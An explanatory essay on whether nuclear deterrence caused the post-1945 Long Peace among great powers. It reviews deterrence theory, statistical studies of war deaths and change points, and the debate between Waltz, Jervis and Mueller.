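# Nuclear deterrence: fewer great-power wars and a larger possible catastrophe

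## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Nuclear deterrence is the prevention of an attack by the threat of nuclear retaliation. A would-be attacker holds back because it expects the harm from retaliation to outweigh what it could gain by attacking. The United States dropped the only two nuclear weapons ever used in war, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. The most powerful states have not fought a general war, one that draws in most of them, since 1945. Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of international security, told Mecklin (2025), in *Harvard's Graham Allison on the second Trump administration*, that the eightieth anniversary of Japan's surrender would mark the longest period without great-power war in modern history.

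Many strategists think nuclear weapons explain much of the peace between the great powers. If they are right, that peace has depended largely on the prospect of a war far deadlier than any these powers had fought before. The argument has five steps.

1. Wars between great powers have been absent or rare since 1945. This is a historical claim, and its truth depends partly on which states and which wars one counts.
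2. Nuclear deterrence is a large part of the reason. This is a causal claim about wars that did not happen, which makes it the hardest to check.
3. The same weapons raised the number of people a war could kill. This is a physical claim about blast, fire, fallout and their after-effects.
4. Deterrence can fail. This is again a causal claim, about how leaders, crews and warning systems behave under strain; how often they might fail is a statistical question.
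5. Anyone who judges the danger from the quiet record alone will therefore judge it too low. This is a statistical inference from a short record to a rare event.

The conclusion holds even if nuclear weapons had no effect on the great powers' behaviour after 1945. A nuclear war would still be possible, it would still kill on a new scale, and decades of quiet would still be weak evidence against it. Reducing arsenals, however, involves a trade-off only if the weapons did keep the peace. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that deterrence depends on the risk that any nuclear use might grow into a catastrophe. Smaller arsenals might make the worst war less deadly and, for the same reason, make some war more likely.

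In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) grants that deterrence makes a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine. Most of the dangers Bunn lists are instead unintended escalation, miscalculation in a crisis, accidents, unauthorized use and decisions based on wrong information. A leader facing a devastating defeat might also gamble that a limited nuclear strike would stop the enemy without provoking a full reply. Small risks like these accumulate. If the annual probability of nuclear war were a constant one in a thousand, the chance of at least one such war in eighty years would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or about 8 percent. A world with that risk would very probably have reached 2025 without a nuclear war, and its inhabitants could easily have concluded that there was no risk.

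### Deterrence by retaliation

A country can try to prevent an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, with fortifications, air defences and armies. Deterrence by retaliation instead uses the threat of striking back to persuade an enemy that could do terrible damage not to attack. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), the defender must appear able to strike back effectively in certain more or less defined circumstances, the enemy must understand this, and the enemy must then decide that the risks and losses from a move outweigh its advantages. A weapon therefore has no deterrent effect if the enemy doesn't know about it or thinks the threat to use it is a bluff.

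The obvious way to defeat such a threat is to destroy the weapons behind it. A first strike is an attack that could disarm the enemy in one blow, and a second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, explains the difference in *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2015). A crisis becomes dangerous in itself when a first strike could succeed, because each side may fear losing its weapons if it waits. If both sides can be sure of striking back, neither gains by going first and both have time for diplomacy.

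In the 1950s many Western writers assumed that this safer state would come about by itself once both sides had the bomb. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence "is not automatic". He took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had imagined the Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads, each on its own missile, and the United States with ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought that even then only an insane adventurer would attack, because ten hydrogen bombs could do so much damage. Wohlstetter replied that the bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if the bombers were at ten separate points, in shelters that could survive just outside a bomb crater, he argued, each bomber's chance of surviving the attack aimed at it was on the order of one in a million.

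Wohlstetter argued that a retaliatory force has to clear six hurdles, and that survival is only one of them. The force must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, with false alarms and accidents under control. It must survive the enemy's attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker can look for the weakest point in this sequence and choose when to exploit it, so Wohlstetter thought it a mistake to compare the two sides' arsenals weapon for weapon.

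Scouras applies the same subtraction to the modern American arsenal. The calculation starts with the total stock of warheads and removes those in storage, then those that are neither ready for rapid launch nor based where they could survive, then those that an attack would destroy, and finally those that would malfunction or be stopped by Russian defences. The remainder is the number of warheads that both sides can reasonably expect to explode on Russian targets in a retaliatory strike. On this view, deterrence depends on that number rather than on the size of the arsenal.

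By the mid-1960s, missile submarines and hardened underground silos had made a disarming strike much harder. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* describes the Soviet Union's new dispersed and hardened silos as a sign that Moscow also wanted a protected retaliatory force. Each side could now destroy the other as a modern industrial state, no matter which struck first. This condition is called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

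The phrase "mutual assured destruction" combines a planning standard with a state of the world. "Assured destruction" was McNamara's standard for American forces. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* describes it as an unmistakable ability to destroy an attacker "as a viable society", even after a surprise first strike. McNamara set the level at one-third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The destruction became mutual when the Soviet Union could do the same to the United States. No American planner had set out to bring this about, so Freedman calls it a condition and not a deliberate policy choice. The reasoning is older than the forces. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* traces it to Bernard Brodie and his co-authors, who wrote in 1946 that neither country could feel even reasonably safe unless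 an atomic attack by one was certain to bring a devastating atomic reply from the other.

McNamara did not assume the threat would always work. The same Pentagon document allows that deterrence could fail "by accident or miscalculation" and calls for forces that could limit the damage if it did. The fourth step of the argument was therefore part of official American thinking in the years when mutual destruction became assured.

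### Great-power war and the Long Peace

A great-power war is a war with at least one of the most powerful states of the day on each side. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period since 1945, which has had no general war among such states, the "Long Peace". In a 1986 article quoted by International Policy Digest, he credited the Cold War with "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" in the twentieth century. In a 1987 passage reproduced by E-International Relations, he listed the limited wars, revolutions and civil violence of the same decades and asked whether the term was not "stretching things a bit". He kept it because he was describing relations between the great powers, so it does not cover the other wars of the period, in which millions died.

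Whether great-power war has been absent since 1945 or merely rare depends largely on how the Korean War is classified. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, count ten wars since 1816 with major powers on both sides, roughly one every two decades. Their list begins with the Crimean War, includes both world wars and two brief Soviet-Japanese border conflicts in 1938 and 1939, and ends with the Korean War of 1950–53, in which the United States, Britain and France fought China. Korea qualifies because the Correlates of War project, the most widely used data set on international war, classifies China as a major power from 1950. Other scholars doubt that China had that standing so soon after its revolution. By the project's coding, the last great-power war ended in 1953, but Korea never became a general war, so it did not end the Long Peace in Gaddis's sense.

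Choices of this kind also change how remarkable the peace looks. Siverson and Ward cite a calculation by the political scientist Jack Levy that, given the previous five centuries, the chance of no war among the leading states in a 44-year stretch was about 0.005. They themselves took the major powers in pairs and counted the 42-year periods in which a pair stayed at peace, 42 years being the time from the Berlin crisis of 1947 to the fall of the Wall. Such periods made up about a third of the total, so a peace of that length between two given powers is not unusual. The two figures measure different things, since peace within a whole group is much harder to keep than peace within one pair. The count is also generous because the periods overlap. Britain and the United States alone account for 62 of them.

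Siverson and Ward make the better point that part of the calm among major powers after 1947 may simply reflect fewer possible opponents. On average, about twenty pairs of major powers could have gone to war between 1871 and 1913, but only about twelve between 1947 and 2000.

### Frequency, severity and the tail

The danger of war over a long period depends on frequency, which is how often wars of a given kind begin, and severity, which is how many people each war kills. The two can move in opposite directions, and among the great powers they did so long before nuclear weapons. Levy, in *War in the Modern Great Power System*, found that over five hundred years great-power wars became less frequent but more serious in every respect except duration. Multiplying frequency by severity gives the expected number of deaths. If some change halved the frequency of great-power wars and made each one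 ten times as deadly, expected deaths per century would rise fivefold, while most generations would notice only that there were fewer wars.

Severity can mean either the death tolls of recorded wars (observed severity) or the death tolls that existing weapons could cause (possible severity). The gap between the two was narrower before 1945, since the great powers used most of the weapons they had. McNamara, in the 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, warned that thermonuclear war could "dwarf any catastrophe" in human history, and Scouras thinks its toll might exceed that of all previous wars combined. Averages of past wars can't include that toll because no thermonuclear war has been fought.

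Averages can mislead even when they cover only wars that have already happened. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War project lists for 1823 to 2003. The median war killed about 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16,634,907, more than two thousand times as many. If all 95 wars had been of median size, their combined battle deaths would have been about 750,000, less than a twentieth of those in the Second World War. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total. These figures exclude civilians and the indirect victims of hunger and disease. Scholars use battle deaths because armies count their dead more reliably than anyone counts the other victims.

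Scholars call the pattern's mathematical form Richardson's Law, after L. F. Richardson, who studied the sizes of wars in the mid-twentieth century. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset and colleagues fit a power law in which the likelihood of a war of size *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −1.53. On that curve, wars above any given size are only a little over three times as common as wars above ten times that size. Very large wars are therefore rare but not anomalous, and several decades can pass without one while the underlying risk stays the same. Part of the explanation is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. In the yearly data since 1946, a war's death toll could jump to ten or even a hundred times the previous year's, and equally steep falls were about as likely.

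### The main camps

The oldest and most widely held view is that nuclear weapons have prevented war between the great powers. Lebow and Stein report in *Deterrence and the Cold War* that politicians, generals and most academic strategists believed the American arsenal had restrained the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further, arguing that "any state will be deterred by another state's second-strike forces", even small ones (quoted in *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest).

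The psychologist Steven Pinker, by contrast, gives nuclear weapons little credit for the peace and attributes it to a growing rejection of violence. Allison mainly credits the alliances and institutions that the United States and its partners built after 1945, while Siverson and Ward doubt that the peace is unusual enough to need a special explanation. The critics whom Lebow and Stein describe see nuclear weapons as a root cause of the superpowers' conflict. A speaker in the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* thinks it is hard, perhaps impossible, to know for certain what effect the weapons have had.

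Freedman, writing in Engelsberg Ideas, comes closest to the five-step argument. He argues that fear of nuclear war restrained the great powers, and that nobody should expect such a peace to last indefinitely.

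## Whether recorded war deaths fell after 1945

In the late 1990s a bar chart began to circulate in the American defence community, showing war deaths as a percentage of world population for each period since 1600. The figure was about 2 percent for the seventeenth century, 1.85 percent for the eighteenth, and 0.1 percent for the decades after the Second World War. Ice, Scouras and Toton (2022) traced the chart's history in *Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era*. They call the oldest version they found the "G.I. Joe" chart because it has a Bill Mauldin cartoon of an infantryman above the bar for the Second World War.

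U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, redrew the chart for a 1998 report on nuclear policy. The caption stated that wartime deaths as a share of population had declined significantly in the fifty years since the nuclear era began. More versions followed between 2006 and 2014, and a new chart of the same design appeared in the *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. The text beside it said that the absence of great-power conflict had coincided with "a dramatic and sustained reduction in the number of lives lost to war". "Coincided" does not assert a cause, but the review's official summary credits nuclear weapons with deterring catastrophic war against great powers in ways that non-nuclear forces cannot, which clearly implies that they helped reduce war deaths.

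The chart covers all wars, but the first step of the deterrence argument concerns only wars between great powers. Those powers could stop fighting each other while other wars kept total deaths unchanged. The officials' case holds only if total deaths fell below both the level of the world wars and that of ordinary centuries.

### Rebuilding the chart

Ice and colleagues first tried to rebuild the G.I. Joe chart from the two sources it cites, the 1994 *World Almanac* for population and Ruth Leger Sivard's *World Military and Social Expenditures* for war deaths. They estimated each bar's start and end dates from the drawing, added up the deaths in that period and divided the total by the world population at the period's midpoint. Their percentages came close to the chart's after 1900 but differed widely before then. The earlier mismatch is especially damaging because the claim that the nuclear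 era was uniquely peaceful depends on the comparison with those earlier centuries.

Later versions, up to 2014, cited no data. Some had extra bars between the world wars and after 1945, but the neighbouring bars kept their old heights. The last bar in all of them ran to 2000, although Sivard's tables stop in 1995.

Ice and colleagues learned how the 2018 chart was made by email from the Historical Office of the Secretary of Defense. Its staff had taken deaths from Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog, "with some additional verification" from Sivard's 1996 report. It was unclear how they had combined the two, so Ice and colleagues ran the calculation on each source separately. The results roughly matched the official chart for the first three centuries, but for the twentieth century the official percentages were well below those from either source. The bar for 1946–1999 was labeled 0.4 percent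 but drawn at a height between 0.25 and 0.3 percent.

Joining data from different sources is risky because the sources disagree so much. Ice and colleagues compared four databases that cover long periods and found large gaps between them, which they attribute to different definitions of a war, different rules about which deaths count and different standards of verification. When a series switches from one source to another, a rise or fall may reflect only the switch. They therefore chose not to extend their own series with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose figures begin in 1989.

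Even the reconstructions by Ice and colleagues showed a sharp drop after 1945, which they attribute to the unequal widths of the chart's bars. The first three bars cover a century each and the later ones much less. If war killed 0.01 percent of humanity every year for four hundred years, a bar for a century would stand at 1 percent and a bar for fifty years at 0.5 percent, and a reader would think that deaths had halved. Width explains only part of the drop in the original chart. Its 1.85 percent for the eighteenth century comes to 0.0185 percent a year. If the last bar covers the 45 years to 1990, its 0.1 percent comes to about 0.002 percent a year. Adjusting for width reduces the gap from eighteenfold to eightfold, and the remaining gap depends on the early figures that Ice and colleagues could not reproduce.

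A bar of 2 percent for the seventeenth century means that war deaths over the whole century equalled 2 percent of the people alive at one moment in the middle of it. This figure is also easy to misread as the share of people who died in war, which was a good deal smaller because several generations lived through parts of the century. The error is smaller for shorter periods.

Ice and colleagues therefore drew a new series of annual war death rates from 1600 to the late 1990s. They kept the Conflict Catalog and Sivard's tables separate, spread each war's deaths evenly over its duration and divided by an estimate of that year's population. In the new series, death rates in the nuclear era are well below those of the first half of the twentieth century. They are about the same as those in long periods before the First World War, and at some points slightly higher.

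That is enough to reject the claim that postwar deaths were uniquely low, but not to settle whether anything changed. Ice and colleagues could not estimate error margins for either source, and they expect the figures to be less reliable for earlier periods. The databases list few wars outside Europe, North America and Asia before 1800. These missing wars make the early centuries look calmer than they were, so the redrawn series may hide part of a real decline.

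### Clauset's test for a change in the risk

Any irregular series has calm stretches. To judge whether the years since 1945 are just another one, an analyst needs to know what the record would probably look like if the underlying risk of war had never changed. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) took such a model from Richardson. It is "stationary", meaning that its rules stay fixed, and it combines Richardson's power law for the sizes of wars with the same chance every year that a new war will start.

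Clauset fitted both parts of the model to the 95 interstate wars of 1823–2003 in the Correlates of War data. The power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths well (p = 0.78), and a constant yearly chance of a new war fits the gaps between wars acceptably (p = 0.13). A new war began every 1.91 years on average. A p-value near zero in either test would have been evidence against the model.

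Clauset then simulated alternative histories by keeping the 95 starting years and giving each war a new size, drawn at random from the list of actual sizes, with repeats allowed. Clauset defined large wars as the top quarter by size, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, and counted how many began in each period. Repeating this many times shows how much the count varies by luck alone. In the real record, 19 large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years on average, and ten of them began between 1914 and 1939. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

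In the simulations, a calm at least as long and as deep as the one after 1940 appeared with probability 0.622, and a burst of violence like that of 1914–1939 with probability 0.107. Neither is rare enough to count against a constant risk. Clauset illustrates why with a country in which people's heights follow a power law. Most people there would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who met them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and could easily conclude that giants had died out.

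The figure of 0.622 is the chance that a simulated history contains such a calm somewhere in its 181 years. The chance that one particular period would be so calm is much lower. The Correlates of War data list 38 interstate wars since 1946. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, the expected number of large wars would be nine or ten, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 6 percent. This lower figure is relevant only if there was a reason other than their calm to single out the postwar decades. Believers in nuclear deterrence can cite the arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945 as that reason, but 6 percent is still slightly above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

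Clauset then asked how long the calm would have to last before it counted as a change. He extended the simulations past 2003 with new wars at the historical rate, and compared them with a record in which large wars continued at the postwar pace of one every 12.8 years. The two became distinguishable only after about another hundred years. With no large wars at all after 2003, it would have taken just a few decades less. In an interview with Nautilus, *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that including where wars happen, who fights them and why in the model might shorten that time.

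A test that needs another century of data could easily miss a real change. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel report in *After the Hemoclysm* that their own, similar tests had less than an even chance of detecting a true 30 percent fall in the rate at which wars of above-median size begin. Clauset accepts that 95 wars are a small sample, and interprets the results to mean that there may have been a change after 1945 but it cannot have been dramatic.

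Clauset also suggests why a worldwide count might stay flat while the great powers remained at peace with one another. Europe became much calmer after 1945, while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If the two trends roughly cancelled out, the total would look stationary by coincidence, and the global test would be unsuitable for detecting a peace among a handful of states.

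### Studies that find a break

Other researchers have estimated the date of any change from the data. In a change-point analysis, a statistician divides the series into segments, fits each one separately and checks whether the fit improves enough to outweigh a penalty for each division. The penalty keeps ordinary fluctuations from being mistaken for lasting changes.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, applied this method to the same set of 95 interstate wars and found the series less stationary than earlier research had indicated. They put the most likely break at 1950. In their model, the probability that a war causes at most *z* battle deaths is

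F(z) = [ ((z − 1000)/μ)^θ / (1 + ((z − 1000)/μ)^θ) ]^α, for z ≥ 1000.

μ sets the general scale of wars, θ sets how heavy the upper tail is, and α adjusts the shape of the distribution below the tail. All three can change at the break. The median war is smaller after the break, and the tail is lighter.

Clauset reached a different conclusion from Nygård and colleagues about the same wars partly because they looked at different parts of the distribution of war sizes. Clauset's simulations count only the largest quarter of wars. Nygård and colleagues fitted the whole distribution, so a shift among small and medium-sized wars also counts towards a break. This gives them more data but makes their result less informative about very large wars, of which there are few on either side of 1950.

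The date is uncertain. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, report that 1939 and 1965 are also likely. They tried to sharpen the estimate by adding the yearly frequency of the word "anti-war" in Google's collection of digitised books, an approach suggested by Pinker, who attributes the peace to changing attitudes. The word counts alone gave a break at 1962, with 1927 and 1971 also plausible. Cunen and Hjort got 1965 when they combined the word counts with the battle deaths, whether they weighted the two sources equally or gave the word counts only a fifth of the weight.

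Combining the series on attitudes and battle deaths works only if a single change lies behind both, which Cunen and Hjort acknowledge is a strong assumption. They present the exercise as an illustration of their method. It adds little to the evidence that deaths fell, because it assumes that attitudes and battle deaths changed together.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, also included civil wars, colonial wars and wars between non-state groups, and looked for breaks in the record without choosing dates in advance. They tested various methods on artificial data with known breaks and found that many common ones detected breaks that were not there. They settled on a procedure with two different penalty rules, and had high confidence in a break only when both rules produced it. In the Correlates of War counts, they found two breaks under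 both rules, one just before the First World War and one just after the Second. When they divided deaths by world population, they also found possible breaks at 1883 and 1994, though the rules agreed less on these. Deaths per head in a second data set, compiled by Kristian Gleditsch, showed a clear break at 1994.

Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, analysed the Correlates of War data for all types of war from 1816 to 2007. Their method lets the analyst favour certain dates by raising the penalty for breaks far from them. They favoured 1914 and 1939 and found breaks at 1913 and 1946. Without this preference, the method had also found several other breaks. Their result agrees with that of Fagan and colleagues but does not independently confirm it, because the two studies used much the same data and Jacobs and Chen steered the method towards particular dates. The method also gives no margin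 of error for the dates.

Breaks around 1913 and 1946 mark off the era of the world wars as exceptionally violent. Fagan and colleagues see this as support for the long-peace hypothesis, since deaths fell after 1945. But they fell from an extraordinary peak, and the breaks are compatible with a postwar world about as violent as the nineteenth century. The redrawn series of Ice and colleagues also shows roughly this pattern.

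### Deaths, deaths per head and numbers of wars

Whether the postwar period was calmer than the nineteenth century depends on whether battle deaths are counted in absolute numbers or relative to world population. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) used 570 civil and interstate wars from 1816 to 2007 to compare the share of wars above a given size before and after each possible turning point. The average probability of a decline never rose above 0.37 when measured in absolute deaths. When deaths were divided by world population, it exceeded 0.66, van Weezel's threshold for calling a decline likely, from 1940 onwards, and the most likely turning point was 1947.

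Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel counted wars using Project Mars, a newer database of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, each with at least 500 battlefield deaths. From 1800 to 1950, about 1.34 such wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 should have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be below 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths, about 40 were expected and 28 occurred, and the chance of so few was about 3 percent. For distinctly larger wars, the evidence was too weak to reject an unchanged rate.

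The fall in Project Mars comes from wars becoming less frequent. The typical war after 1950 killed slightly more people in battle than the typical war before it, whereas Nygård and colleagues found the reverse in the Correlates of War data. The two databases also disagree about the nineteenth century in other ways. Spagat and colleagues give the following yearly averages from both.

| Years after 1950 compared with the nineteenth century | Correlates of War, interstate wars | Project Mars, conventional wars |
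|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths per year | About three times as many | Almost one and a half times as many |
| Battle deaths per year, per head of world population | Slightly more | Less than half as many |
| Wars begun per year | About twice as many | A little over half as many |

The Correlates of War project counts a nineteenth-century war as interstate only if Britain or France recognised the parties as states. Its list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none in China before 1884, long after the Opium Wars. It also leaves out the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars. The first war on the list began in 1823, so the Napoleonic Wars are missing. These gaps make the past look more peaceful, and Spagat and colleagues argue that they bias the data against finding a decline. The criticism applies to the tests by Clauset and by Nygård and colleagues,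 since both depend on the interstate list.

Project Mars covers only conventional wars, fought by organised forces in direct battle. It leaves out purely guerrilla conflicts but includes wars with both kinds of fighting, such as Vietnam, so this omission matters less than the interstate list's exclusion of all civil wars. Clauset and colleagues count 38 interstate wars since 1946, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, with an average of 20,858. These averages imply about 3.5 million deaths in interstate wars and 4 million in civil wars, so a study of interstate wars alone misses more than half of the postwar total.

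The argument for dividing war deaths by world population is that the result approximates the average person's risk of dying in war. Spagat and colleagues compare this with homicide rates. In 2018 India had more than twelve times as many homicides as El Salvador, but its rate per head was less than a sixteenth of El Salvador's, and both facts are useful. Clauset objects that dividing by population assumes war deaths should grow in proportion to it, which would mean that doubling Canada's population should make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so much in two centuries that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if the wars stayed the same.

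Both sides are right, but they are answering different questions. Battle deaths per head show how likely a person was to die in battle in 1970 compared with 1870. They are less suited to showing whether states have become less prone to large wars, because they also fall when the population grows. The officials who used the G.I. Joe chart relied on deaths per head even though they wanted to know whether states had become less prone to large wars.

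Nearly all of these studies count only soldiers killed in fighting, which has probably hidden part of the decline. The Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed at least 20 million people by the usual estimates, mostly civilians, but the Correlates of War project records only about 111,000 battle deaths for it. In every war before the Second World War, disease killed more American military personnel than the enemy did. But doctors now save many soldiers who would once have died, and the political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that falling battle deaths therefore overstate the decline of war. Spagat and colleagues accept that medicine saves more soldiers but think that those saved lives are part of the decline.

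The evidence so far indicates that battle deaths fell steeply, by every measure, from their level in the world wars. Conventional wars probably also began less often after 1950 than in the nineteenth century, and the risk per person was probably lower, but the Correlates of War data show the opposite on both points. There is no good evidence that the very largest wars have become less likely.

### From a break to a cause

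Several explanations would fit even a well-dated break. Spagat and colleagues connect the break around 1950 with the Korean War. North Korea tried to conquer the South, the American-led forces then tried to conquer the North, and both attempts ended in disaster. In their account, leaders on both sides learned from the war how dangerous it was to overturn the status quo by force, and American planners worked out an idea of limited war, which they had hardly considered before. Spagat and colleagues add that decolonisation, United Nations peacekeeping, more restrained methods of fighting and the end of the Cold War later helped to limit violence. They also note that nuclear weapons were nearly used in the Korean War, so fear of the bomb may be part of the Korean explanation.

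The range of possible dates for the break makes it even harder to choose between explanations. A break in 1939 would predate nuclear weapons. A break in 1950 would fit both the start of a two-sided nuclear rivalry and the Korean War. By 1965 the superpowers were building forces that could survive a first strike, so if secure retaliation deters war, its largest effect might be expected then, but that date also fits the change in attitudes that Pinker describes. Battle deaths from 95 wars aren't enough to determine which date is right, let alone which explanation.

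Fagan and colleagues think the search for causes has distorted the debate. Scholars tend to demand a historical explanation before they accept a break in the trend, and some look for breaks that support an explanation they already hold. Ice and colleagues point out that no analysis of past war deaths can reveal how many people would have died if nobody had invented nuclear weapons. Medicine, conventional arms, alliances and trade all changed in the same decades. Finding out whether the weapons made a difference requires historical research into whether they prevented particular conflicts or kept them from growing.

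## Whether nuclear weapons prevented great-power war

Because nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons, anyone who credits them with the peace has to judge how likely a great-power war would have been without them and how much they lowered that chance. Mueller (1988), in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, objected that believers in deterrence simply assume the war would have happened. Much of his disagreement with other political scientists, such as Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, is about how likely war would have been without the weapons.

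### The case for the weapons

According to Waltz, a leader considering a conventional war can hope to win quickly, or at least to lose without losing everything. That hope depends on a comparison of two armies, which governments often get wrong. A leader facing a nuclear-armed opponent needs to know only that a few warheads would probably get through and that each could destroy a city. Because this destruction is nearly certain and easy to foresee, Waltz expected even reckless rulers to be careful. In a passage that Mueller quotes, Waltz and Robert Art called the chance of war between America and Russia "practically nil" because of both sides' military preparations and their fear of escalation. Waltz also applied the argument to new nuclear states. His phrase "more may be better", quoted in an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, meant that the prospect of mutual destruction would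 stabilise every international rivalry.

The origins of the two world wars lend this some support. Mueller himself points out that the governments that started them did not want long wars of attrition and thought they could avoid them. In 1914 most expected a short, decisive war, and in the 1930s Germany and Japan repeatedly succeeded with bluff and quick campaigns. If great wars begin when leaders underestimate the destruction they will cause, nuclear weapons should prevent some of them, because the destruction from a nuclear war is so hard to underestimate.

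Jervis called the change a "nuclear revolution". In earlier wars, a country usually had to defeat the enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's society. Once both sides have a second-strike capability, a country can win every battle and still have its cities destroyed. Jervis inferred that the superpowers would stay at peace, that crises between them would be rare, and that a lead in warheads would bring little political advantage. An attacker would also hesitate to start a small war because it could not be sure the war would stay small. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of four books by critics of the theory, finds that the critics' own arguments support this last point, since fear of unintended escalation still restrains countries.

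The theory explains what governments did in peacetime less well. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* points out that NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums every year preparing for a great conventional war. They had little reason to do so if secure retaliation made both sides safe. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that the nuclear-revolution school also failed to predict much of American nuclear strategy and of American efforts to stop other states from getting the bomb. It accepts the school's most important claim, that few if any political aims were worth a thermonuclear war. A government can believe that and still arm heavily, so the arms race does not refute the claim about war, but it does suggest that leaders trusted mutual deterrence less than the theory implies they should have.

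Gaddis counted nuclear weapons as an important cause of peace, among several others. A world divided between two powers was simple enough for ordinary statesmen to manage. The United States and the Soviet Union were far apart and hardly traded with each other, so they had few everyday quarrels. Reconnaissance satellites made it hard to prepare a surprise attack in secret. Both governments also came to follow unwritten rules, such as respecting each other's spheres of influence and avoiding direct combat between their forces. Nuclear weapons may have prevented war partly through these other causes, since fear of nuclear war was a good reason to keep the rules. This makes Gaddis's account more plausible than one that relies on a single cause, but also harder to test, because most of the causes were present at the same time.

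### Mueller's case against

Mueller agrees that a nuclear war would be horrible, but argues that another world war without nuclear weapons would have been horrible enough to deter anyone who mattered. The Second World War killed some 50 million people and destroyed the three regimes that started it. He compares the two kinds of war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and from the fifth. The higher jump is more frightening to think about, but anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying will avoid both.

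Memory cannot be the whole explanation, since the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller argues that some major powers still wanted to expand by conquest after 1918, whereas after 1945 the only states able to start another world war were the two biggest winners of the Second. Each dominated its own sphere, and neither had a grievance worth such a war. Soviet ideology also favoured revolution, subversion and civil war over a direct attack on a major power.

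Winston Churchill believed in 1950 that only the American bomb kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. Mueller doubts that Soviet leaders wanted the region enough to risk invading it, or that they could have conquered it quickly. Even if they had done so, they would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains and no means of stopping American mobilisation. They knew the American war economy at first hand because it had supplied them during the Second World War with 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and more than half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. Stalin, who judged a country's power by its production figures, had reason to fear a long conventional war against the United States.

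Mueller also sees a much older trend away from war. The Netherlands stopped competing with the great powers in 1713 and Sweden in 1721, though both still had larger armies than Britain. Before 1914 many educated people thought war was natural or even good for a nation, but most Europeans stopped thinking so after the First World War. Mueller thinks Hitler was almost the only person left in Europe willing to risk another. France and Germany have shown no sign of going to war with each other since 1945. None of the 43 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1980 was in the developed world.

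These last facts are Mueller's best evidence, because nuclear weapons do little to explain them. Nobody thinks the bomb prevented a war between Spain and Italy, or a civil war in Belgium. If rich societies were giving up war for other reasons, those reasons probably also affected the nuclear powers among them.

However, the evidence for the trend is weaker than it appears. Mueller counts almost no wars among the world's 48 richest countries between 1945 and 1988. He ranks countries by their 1975 incomes, which put Iraq and Iran 49th and 50th, so the count excludes the war they fought from 1980 to 1988. Mueller replies that using 1985 incomes would make the list of warless countries longer. Since 1988, the wars in the former Yugoslavia and Russia's invasion of Ukraine have shown that industrial societies in Europe can still fight large wars.

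### What leaders did in the crises

Waltz's and Mueller's accounts imply different behavior in the crises between 1945 and 1991. If Waltz is right that fear of nuclear retaliation kept the peace, the United States should have been bolder before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and for some years afterwards while the Soviet arsenal was small. Both sides should then have become more careful as their retaliatory forces grew more secure. On Mueller's account, both should have been careful from the beginning, regardless of their arsenals.

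The early crises fit Mueller's argument better. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, only the United States had atomic bombs, but it flew in supplies instead of forcing its way through. Some Americans later proposed a preventive atomic attack on the Soviet Union. General Omar Bradley and others called this folly, because the Soviet army could still invade Western Europe and draw the United States into another long, bloody war. The prospect of a conventional war thus restrained the United States even though it had nearly all the atomic bombs.

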